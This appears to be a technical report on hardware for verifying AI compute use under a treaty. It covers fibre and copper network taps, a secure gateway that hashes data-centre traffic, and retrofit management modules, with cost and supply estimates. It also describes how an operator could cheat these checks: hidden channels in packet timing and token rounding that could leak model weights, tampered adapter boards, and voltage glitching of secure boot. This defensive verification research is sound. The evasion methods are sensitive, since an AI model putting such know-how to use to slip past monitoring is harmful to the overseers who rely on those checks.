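Hashes of very short messages would be unsafe, because the verifier could hash every possible token and look for a match. Covering at least ten tokens with each hash would prevent this.

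The verifier doesn't need to check many records. If 0.1% of them are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Why the two sides don't have to trust the same chip

Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that the taps are a critical point of failure for both sides. A compromised tap could leak the prover's secrets or send the verifier false hashes.

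One answer is to build a chip that both sides trust, but Cankaya recommends giving this much lower priority. He writes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build jointly trusted electronics, and have failed with all but extremely simple chips. Even a safe hashing chip wouldn't be enough, because a tap on a fibre also needs a complex signal processor to turn light into bits.

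In his alternative, each side trusts only its own chips. The verifier supplies the tap, and a splitter on the tap's output fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own records and compares them with this copy. If the tap sends anything else, they won't match.

The tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. A device belonging to the prover therefore receives the hashes and resends them on a fixed schedule. A second splitter returns a copy of the resent hashes to the tap, so the verifier can check that the device did not change them.

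Both sides must trust the splitters, but these are much easier to inspect than chips. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine with a microscope. This would remove much of the joint inspection that makes a standard module expensive. Cankaya hasn't yet settled how the system should raise a secure alarm when the two sides' devices disagree.

### Three places to put a tap

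| Position | What the tap records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The building's uplinks | Prompts, answers, remote commands and files that enter or leave | Traffic inside the building |
| The front-end link of each server or rack | Similar traffic, but for a known group of accelerators | Direct traffic between accelerators, and storage traffic if it has its own network |
| Links between accelerators | Partial results of training or inference | Traffic that stays at a lower level, such as inside one rack |

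The uplinks are the easiest place to start because a few fibres carry all the traffic. Front-end taps need more devices but show which machines received a prompt or a file. For inference, Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around a few hundred accelerators so that the fastest traffic never crosses a tap. For training, the boundary might have to surround the whole cluster.

Taps between accelerators would record partial results that mean little on their own, so the prover would have to label each transfer with its job and training step. The verifier could then check a sample of the transfers by rerunning part of the job.

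*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI, where Cankaya works, describes a simpler option for these links. A device would limit the speed of the traffic, without recording it, so that a group of accelerators could run models but not train them with other groups.

### What would the taps cost?

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, gives these estimates:

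| Taps on | Share of data-centre cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Uplinks | Under 0.01% | Full recording of 100 times the expected customer traffic |
| Storage network | 0.3–0.5% | Full hashing, with links 6% busy on average |
| Optical links between accelerators | 0.2–1.5% | Random samples, with the cost depending on the level of the network |

The uplink estimate starts from 256 H100 or H200 accelerators that produce about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token takes about 250 bytes with its packaging, so the group sends 0.77 gigabits a second. At that rate, 200,000 accelerators send about 600 gigabits a second.

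Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic. The taps would then need about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical modules at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with 200,000 accelerators, cost about $9.3 billion.

The factor of 100 is a guess, because Cankaya had no data on how much traffic leaves AI data centres. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the uplink taps would still only be about 0.1% of the data centre's cost. These figures exclude the physical security needed to stop someone from bypassing the taps.

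For the links between accelerators, the cheapest design puts a splitter on every fibre that leaves a group of 256 accelerators, and an optical switch connects one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a recorder. This costs about $25,000 for a group worth $12 million, or 0.2% of the group's value. It records about 0.01% of the traffic, but the prover can't predict which part. Costs rise at lower levels of the network, where operators may have to replace optical modules.

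Cankaya's appendix also gives 0.6–0.75% for the storage network. The parts it lists add up to $35,000–60,000 per group, which matches the lower range, 0.3–0.5%. The higher range would fit if the network also needed about $40,000 of new optical modules.

Supply may be a bigger obstacle than price. The world has about 15 million H100-equivalents, so one optical switch for every 256 of them would require around 58,600 switches. Cankaya cites a market forecast that the industry will make just over 50,000 such switches in 2029. He therefore expects a treaty to start with the uplinks, add storage within about a year and extend to the links between accelerators over several years.

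### Why is fibre easier to tap than copper?

A fibre splitter diverts some of the light into a second fibre. It needs no power and adds no delay, but it weakens the signal. An even split loses 3 dB, or half the light, according to the Fiber Optic Association's reference page *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices*. That loss is too much for one common type of 400-gigabit link, which may tolerate only 2.7 dB in total.

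Cankaya therefore considers splitters that divert 5% or 10% of the light. Diverting 10% weakens the main signal by about 0.5 dB and produces a copy 10 dB weaker than the original. A good receiver can just about read that copy on many of today's links, but links with twice the signalling rate will probably need an amplifier. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that some links already have little light to spare, so even a loss of 0.5 dB would make more of them fail.

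Copying the signal with a splitter works only with single-mode fibre, which has a narrow core and carries data over longer distances. Many shorter links use multimode fibre because its optical modules are cheaper. Cankaya doesn't expect splitters to be practical on multimode links, because the copy would be too weak and no suitable amplifier exists.

Copper has no equivalent of a splitter. At 224 gigabits a second per lane, the signal can lose up to 45 dB, which leaves about 1/32,000 of its power. A tap has to digitise the signal, correct the distortion and send out a new copy. Retimers already do this, but current ones add about 60 nanoseconds each, and Cankaya expects more delay at 224 gigabits. Data going from one accelerator to another through a switch crosses two cables, so the taps would delay it by at least 120 nanoseconds.

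Both ways of tapping copper need help from a manufacturer:

- The switch chip could copy some of the traffic that it already handles in digital form. This adds no delay, but for NVLink it requires a new chip from NVIDIA, and the verifier would have to trust that chip's copy.
- A retimer on the cable could pass a copy to the verifier. Standard retimers don't have an output for this, so their makers would have to add one.

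Cankaya thinks either approach would take at least a year to reach production and would be expensive.

### NVIDIA's copper and Huawei's fibre

HGX servers have no NVLink cables to tap, and the NVL72's NVLink cables are copper, so an optical splitter can record traffic between NVL72 racks but not among the 72 accelerators inside a rack.

This gap will grow as NVIDIA connects more accelerators with copper. Cankaya claims that the planned NVL576 could train a model at today's frontier in a single rack. This claim seems too strong for the largest runs, though smaller jobs would fit easily. Even if each of the rack's 576 processors averaged 10^16 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than six months.

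A module outside the server could reach more of the traffic in Huawei's CloudMatrix384, because its nodes exchange UnifiedBus traffic over fibre. A verifier would need to cover 48 × 56 = 2,688 links, each carrying 400 gigabits a second in each direction. Recording all the traffic would be impractical, but random sampling could work, as it could between groups of NVIDIA accelerators.

Cankaya based his cost estimates on NVIDIA systems, so someone would still have to measure how much light Huawei's links can lose and still work. Splitters would miss larger jobs on the Atlas 950 because the links inside its cabinets are electrical. Splitters might still work on the fibres leaving an Ascend 960 board, but if the board's near-packaged optics proved unsuitable, they would be much harder to replace.

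### The Secure Gateway Device

In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed the Secure Gateway Device, a tap for the building's uplinks. It would sit between the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic and the network that distributes it to the servers. There the device could hash readable data. If the prover also encrypted the internal traffic, the device would hash the encrypted version, and the prover would store the keys for later checks.

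A simple recorder would miss messages hidden in the way packets are sent. For example, a data centre that opens a connection can choose from about 28,000 port numbers, which is enough to hide almost 15 bits. The gateway therefore changes the traffic as well as hashing it:

1. It replaces port numbers and other free choices in the packet headers with random values. Each side first commits to a secret number and then reveals it, and the device combines the two. Neither side can control the result.
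2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most information hidden in their timing.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the hashes out through the splitters described above.

The design assumes that every connection out of the building passes through the device and that inspectors monitor the site. It also assumes that most of the traffic is language-model answers to outside customers, so it would suit a data centre that sells access to a model better than one that trains models.

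Cankaya and colleagues leave it to other parts of a verification system, not the gateway, to rerun workloads, decide whether they are legal, find undeclared data centres and stop hidden messages from coming in with users' prompts. Treaty rules would have to limit outgoing data that nobody can check, such as temperature readings.

The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Small rounding differences can change a token when a verifier reruns a model, so the check has to tolerate some mismatches. A prover could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, they could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days.

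That is a worst case in which the attacker controls every answer. Cankaya and colleagues reply that the leak could shrink towards zero if the prover records details such as how it groups requests, because a rerun can then reproduce the answer exactly. DeepSeek has released software that makes one of its large models give the same output every time, supposedly with little loss of speed.

Nobody has built the complete gateway. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans packet headers and timing at 100 gigabits a second. The German stock exchange used 60 FPGA-based devices to record and timestamp its traffic. Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with reruns on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

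### Would the same tap work everywhere?

Nearly the same tap would work on the uplinks, whichever vendor made the servers. It would need optical modules for a few link speeds, but the packets would have the same format in an American data centre with NVIDIA accelerators as in a Chinese one with Ascends. The same is true of front-end links that use Ethernet. Huawei's RDMA network also runs over Ethernet, as do the links between Gaudi servers.

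InfiniBand, which many NVIDIA clusters use, NVIDIA's NVLink and Huawei's UnifiedBus each have their own packet format. The format matters even if the tap only computes hashes, because operators don't normally keep packet headers and so couldn't reproduce a hash that included them. Either the tap has to find each packet's contents and hash only those, or the prover has to store the headers too.

An FPGA can be reprogrammed for each protocol, so the same board might still work. But inspectors would have to review each version, and the designers would need the protocol's details. Recording short raw samples, with labels supplied by the prover, would require fewer of those details. If the accelerators encrypted their traffic and did not share the keys, as in some confidential computing systems, the verifier could not read the data from either method.

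Fitting a tap is simpler than fitting a board inside a server because it doesn't affect the accelerators' cooling or connectors. Cankaya lists how to power the tap securely as an open question. A failed gateway could also cut off a group of 256 accelerators that together earn around $100,000 a day.

### What if the computation stays inside?

Uplink taps can't directly prevent a prover from running a secret job on approved hardware. But Cankaya and colleagues argue that most useful results are too large to get out through the small leaks that would remain. At 1,000 bits a second, a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send.

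This works well against stolen or secretly trained models, but less well against small results. A 1,000-character answer would take only about eight seconds to send at the same speed. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend combining the gateway with checks on how busy the hardware was. If reruns showed that declared jobs accounted for nearly all of the accelerators' time, little time would be left for a secret job. Taps on the internal links and memory challenges would provide more evidence.

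All of this depends on physical control of the site. Data could bypass the gateway through one unmonitored cable or on a disk that someone carried out. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the tap cabling, everyone who enters, and the devices they touch. Sensors would detect radio and sound signals from the servers, and filters would block signals on the power lines. He aims to keep these hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, since closing them completely is much harder.

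A reader of the online version of Cankaya's overview also objected that a rerun would match exactly only if the prover froze its entire software stack, which would make the system slow and expensive. Cankaya replied that inference software normally gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training checks are ready.

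Another reader asked about training runs split across several data centres, where the connecting links carry far more data than ordinary uplinks. Cankaya would treat each data centre as a separate unit and record random samples of the traffic between them. He expects future data centres to be large enough that most developers won't need to split training runs this way.

False alarms are harder to deal with, because a prover could cheat rarely enough that its violations look like ordinary faults. Cankaya's overview recommends testing the system to learn which faults are typical and agreeing in advance on how to investigate, but it doesn't specify either procedure.

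## Could one core with a different adapter for each server bridge the differences?

One core could probably work in servers from NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei, but each server family would need its own carrier board and settings. The core would be a small module containing the processor, keys, clock and checking logic. The carrier board would connect it to one kind of server, with the right shape, plug and voltages. Both sides would have to inspect the core, the most complex part, only once. The core could still observe only what is within reach of its attachment point.

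Petrie and colleagues recommend using existing technology wherever possible. The closest existing example is an open design for a server-management card from the engineering company Antmicro.

### How Antmicro's card works

In October 2025, Antmicro released a version of OCP's secure control module (DC-SCM) built from two boards. The core is a system-on-module, a 45 × 45 mm board that holds a complete small computer. The manufacturer solders it onto a carrier board that fits a DC-SCM 2.1 slot. The core's pads follow a public standard, OSM-L, so designers can put the same core on other carriers, including ones for servers that don't use DC-SCM.

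The core has two main chips. A processor from NXP runs the management software, OpenBMC, and handles fast connections such as PCIe and Ethernet. An FPGA from Lattice collects sensor signals and serves as the root of trust. It also hides the differences between host boards from the processor, with help from a second FPGA on the host board. Antmicro (2026) explains how the two FPGAs work together. A temperature reading, for example, takes this route:

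1. A sensor on the host board sends the reading over an ordinary two-wire bus.
2. The host board's FPGA combines it with other slow signals.
3. The combined signals cross the connector over LTPI, the tunnelling link, which has one pair of wires for data and one for timing in each direction. The two FPGAs agree on a speed when they start.
4. The card's FPGA separates the signals and sends each one to the input where the processor expects it.
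5. The processor reads the sensor as if a wire ran directly between them.

One server might have its fan controller on bus 3 and another on bus 7. Without changing the card's wiring, an engineer can load a different configuration into the FPGAs so that the processor finds the controller in the same place on both servers.

Antmicro also describes a way to automate this. A small memory chip on the host board stores a file listing the board's parts and connections. Before the server boots, the card's FPGA reads the file and reconfigures itself to match. A treaty would need a stricter version, because the prover could write a false file that labels a busy accelerator's sensor as belonging to an idle one. The core could accept only files that both sides had signed.

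### What has Antmicro demonstrated?

| Capability | Status |
|---|---|
| Reading temperatures and controlling fans on one Intel host board | Demonstrated |
| Sending two-wire buses and simple on/off signals over LTPI | Demonstrated |
| Reading a sensor with a newer carrier and a replaceable core | Demonstrated on a bench, without a real host board |
| Supporting other servers by loading new FPGA configurations | Possible "in principle", according to Antmicro |
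| Reconfiguring the card from the host board's file | Described only |

The demonstration on the Intel board is good evidence that the basic mechanism works, but it covered one host board and didn't collect data from accelerators. Antmicro also had to write a new configuration for the FPGA on the host board. A verification module that used this method would therefore depend on a chip in the prover's server, and inspectors would have to check that chip's configuration too.

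The bench test suggests that some custom low-level software must still be developed for each server, although Antmicro claims that its design eliminates this need. Antmicro's *Open hardware DC‑SCM 2.1 OpenBMC FPGA LTPI DC-MHS* shows that a single temperature sensor needed a route through the FPGA and three pieces of software configuration. An AI server has many more sensors, as well as a separate controller on the accelerator baseboard.

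The core in the bench test plugs into its carrier, so an operator can replace it with a faster, pin-compatible version. Soldering seems better for a treaty, since removing a soldered core is more likely to leave marks. But to upgrade a soldered core, an operator would probably have to replace the carrier too.

Antmicro has published the designs of its circuit boards, but not of the chips on them, which come from other companies. Antmicro's *OSM-L BMC SoM* lists the processor, the FPGA, 8 GB of memory, several flash chips and a power controller. The processor alone has eight cores, which is a lot for two rival governments to inspect.

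A simpler core might do all its checking in an FPGA. Petrie and Aarne point out that an FPGA's regular structure might make physical changes easier to find. Designers can also arrange the same logic in many different ways on the chip, which makes factory sabotage harder because the saboteur doesn't know which part to alter.

### How many designs would a mixed fleet need?

A hypothetical treaty covers 10,000 servers, 2,500 from each of four families. Each NVL72 tray and each CloudMatrix384 node counts as one server. The verifier wants to replace each server's management card with the core. The model counts and card versions below are assumptions.

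| Part of the fleet | Carrier | Host-board models, each with its own firmware mapping |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA HGX servers | DC-SCM 2.0 | 3 |
| NVIDIA NVL72 trays | Smaller card for NVIDIA's tray | 1 |
| AMD OAM servers | DC-SCM 2.1 Type 1 | 2 |
| Huawei Ascend servers | Huawei-specific card | 2 |
| Total | 4 carriers | 8 mappings |

A firmware mapping tells the core where to find each signal and what it means. Inspectors would review 1 core, 4 carriers and 8 mappings, or 13 designs in all. If each server family had a separate module, they would review 4 cores, 4 carriers and 8 mappings, or 16 designs. The common core saves only three reviews, but cores are the hardest designs to review.

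The saving is larger when inspectors take finished devices apart. Suppose a saboteur has altered 1% of the devices in each batch, and inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one. They need to examine about 300 devices from a batch of 10,000 and about 280 from a batch of 2,500. Four different cores in batches of 2,500 would therefore require about 1,120 detailed examinations, compared with about 300 for a common core. Inspectors would still need to examine about 280 of each carrier, but carriers have few chips and are much quicker to check.

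The number of carriers could change. Servers with AMD and NVIDIA accelerators might use the same host board, and could then share a carrier and most of a mapping. Huawei could easily need more than one carrier, because a replacement for CloudMatrix384's Qingtian card would also have to handle network traffic.

A common core doesn't reduce the work of installation. If each swap took half an hour and two inspectors watched, 10,000 swaps would take 10,000 inspector-hours, or about five person-years. Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

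Putting the core on a PCIe card instead could reduce the number of carriers. One carrier would fit ordinary slots in HGX, AMD and some Huawei servers, and a second would fit the drive bays in an NVL72 tray. To read accelerator memory from either location, the core would still need a different driver for each vendor.

### What changes with a new generation?

A new generation of servers wouldn't usually require a new core. The other parts would change at different rates:

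- The carrier changes when the slot's shape or pinout changes, as it did between versions 1.0 and 2.0 of DC-SCM.
- The host-board mapping changes with almost every new host board.
- The rules for interpreting the readings change with each new accelerator. For example, the verifier has to measure again how much computation the chip can do with a given amount of energy.

NVIDIA's recent products show how often this could happen. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation has largely displaced the H100 and H200. One Blackwell model, the B300, now accounts for most of the computing power that NVIDIA sells. A verifier with mappings only for H100 servers would already lack mappings for most new machines.

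A change in encryption could be harder to handle than a new connector. The Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts NVLink and the buses across its GPUs and CPUs, according to VentureBeat, so a core might receive only encrypted data even if its carrier fits perfectly.

### Would the adapter become the weak point?

Every reading would pass through the carrier, which would differ between vendors. A prover could leave the well-inspected core alone and alter the carrier to send the core false readings. In a treaty between the United States and China, each side would worry most about the carriers in the other side's servers, since a flaw in the Huawei carrier, for example, would mainly hide Chinese violations.

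Legitimate engineering tools that could help with such an attack already exist. Antmicro makes a debugging board that sits between a secure control card and the host board. It exposes many of the signals on pins and has sockets for supplying different startup firmware. Antmicro also says a custom version of its test board could imitate parts of a server. A prover could use similar boards to alter readings or connect the core to a fake server.

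A passive carrier would be easier to inspect because it would contain only connectors, copper and simple parts such as capacitors. An inspector could X-ray it and compare the image with the published drawing. Antmicro's carrier has chips for Ethernet, video and USB, so it isn't passive, and one of its USB ports lets a user rewrite the software on both main chips. A treaty version could leave out the video and debugging ports, but some servers would still need active parts to convert voltages. A passive carrier also would not protect against false signals from the host board.

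If the accelerator signed its readings, a tampered carrier could block a reading but couldn't change it. But OCP doesn't require signed power readings, and older accelerators may have no way to add signatures.

Signatures also require the verifier to trust the accelerator again. For their signed workload records, Baker and colleagues assume that both the AI chips and the CPUs have tamper-evident secure boot. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot, in which someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly succeed, and the chip might then sign whatever the prover wanted.

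Cross-checking with a second sensor is the most convincing reply. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker would have to falsify every independent source to avoid detection. If two sensors each miss a certain kind of cheating 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if both send their readings through the same carrier, one altered board can defeat both.

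For the same reason, extra processors don't protect against a bad carrier. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the answer that at least two of them give. This protects against one processor that gives false answers, but if all three receive the same false reading, they will give the same wrong answer.

The second sensor should therefore have its own connection. It could be a trusted power meter or the uplink gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, because neither depends on a carrier. But neither would show exactly what each accelerator was computing, so small violations could still go unnoticed.

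### How much time would a retrofit save?

Petrie and Aarne's estimate for built-in verification hardware adds two stages:

| Stage | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| Waiting for the new generation to replace the old one | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |

If manufacturers began work in October 2026, the new accelerators would take over between mid-2030 and the second half of 2034. The design estimate is rough because NVIDIA doesn't publish its engineering schedules.

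The replacement estimate comes from Epoch AI, which found that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. If that growth continued and every newly installed chip had the verification hardware, chips without it would provide about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years.

Growth has recently been faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power, including other companies' chips, tripled in 2025. At that rate, older chips would fall to the same shares after about two and three years, and the total would be about three to seven years.

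But old chips can remain even as their share of computing power falls. NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell from 87% of NVIDIA's total computing power in late 2022 to 21% in late 2024. Epoch estimates that the combined computing power of the Ampere chips had fallen by only about 8% from its peak.

This matters for a treaty that limits the absolute size of a training run. By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million. The existing stock could therefore support very large projects long after newer chips had overtaken it.

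A retrofit could cover these existing machines without waiting for replacements or for the accelerator makers' design cycles, though it may still need the makers' technical information. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a straightforward retrofit would take two to four years, which overlaps slightly with their range for integrated hardware, starting at 3.7 years.

The two-to-four-year estimate covers firmware updates and retrofits in general, not a common core for four server families. Teams could design the carriers at the same time, so the carrier that took longest would determine when the fleet was ready. That would probably be Huawei's, because its boards have the least public documentation. Retrofitting also needs extra supply-chain security, because someone could divert servers before inspectors installed the module.

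### How do the attachment points compare?

The columns for the four server families show whether a module fits, and the remaining columns cover the other four tests.

| Attachment point | NVIDIA HGX | NVIDIA NVL72 | AMD OAM | Huawei Ascend | Power | What it can observe | Main weakness | One design for all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the accelerator module | Unknown, no public pin list | No, there are no module sockets | Possible, but hard to cool | Unknown, no public pin list | Enough in OAM 2.0, very little in version 1 | All traffic in and out of the accelerator | The prover can remove it | No |
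| Management port | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | From the rack | Power use, temperature and inventory | The prover runs the BMC | Nearly, with different software settings |
| Secure control module slot | In some servers | Yes, with a smaller card | In some servers | Only with a Huawei-specific card | About 20 W | The same readings, plus startup firmware | False signals from the host board | No, but carriers could share a core |
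| PCIe slot | Yes | In a free drive bay | Yes | In some servers | 75 W, or about 25 W in a drive bay | Accelerator memory that the prover shares | Hidden memory or false replies | No, two boards and several drivers |
| Network card | Yes, unless it is built in | Depends on the tray | Yes | Yes, but it misses most traffic between accelerators | 75 W or more | Traffic leaving the server, and some memory | An extra, ordinary network card | No |
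| Cables between accelerators | Between servers | Between racks | Between servers | Between CloudMatrix384 nodes | Separate supply | Samples of partial results | Jobs that never cross a tapped cable | No |
| The building's uplinks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Separate supply | Hashes of prompts, answers and files | Unmonitored exits and work that stays inside | Nearly |
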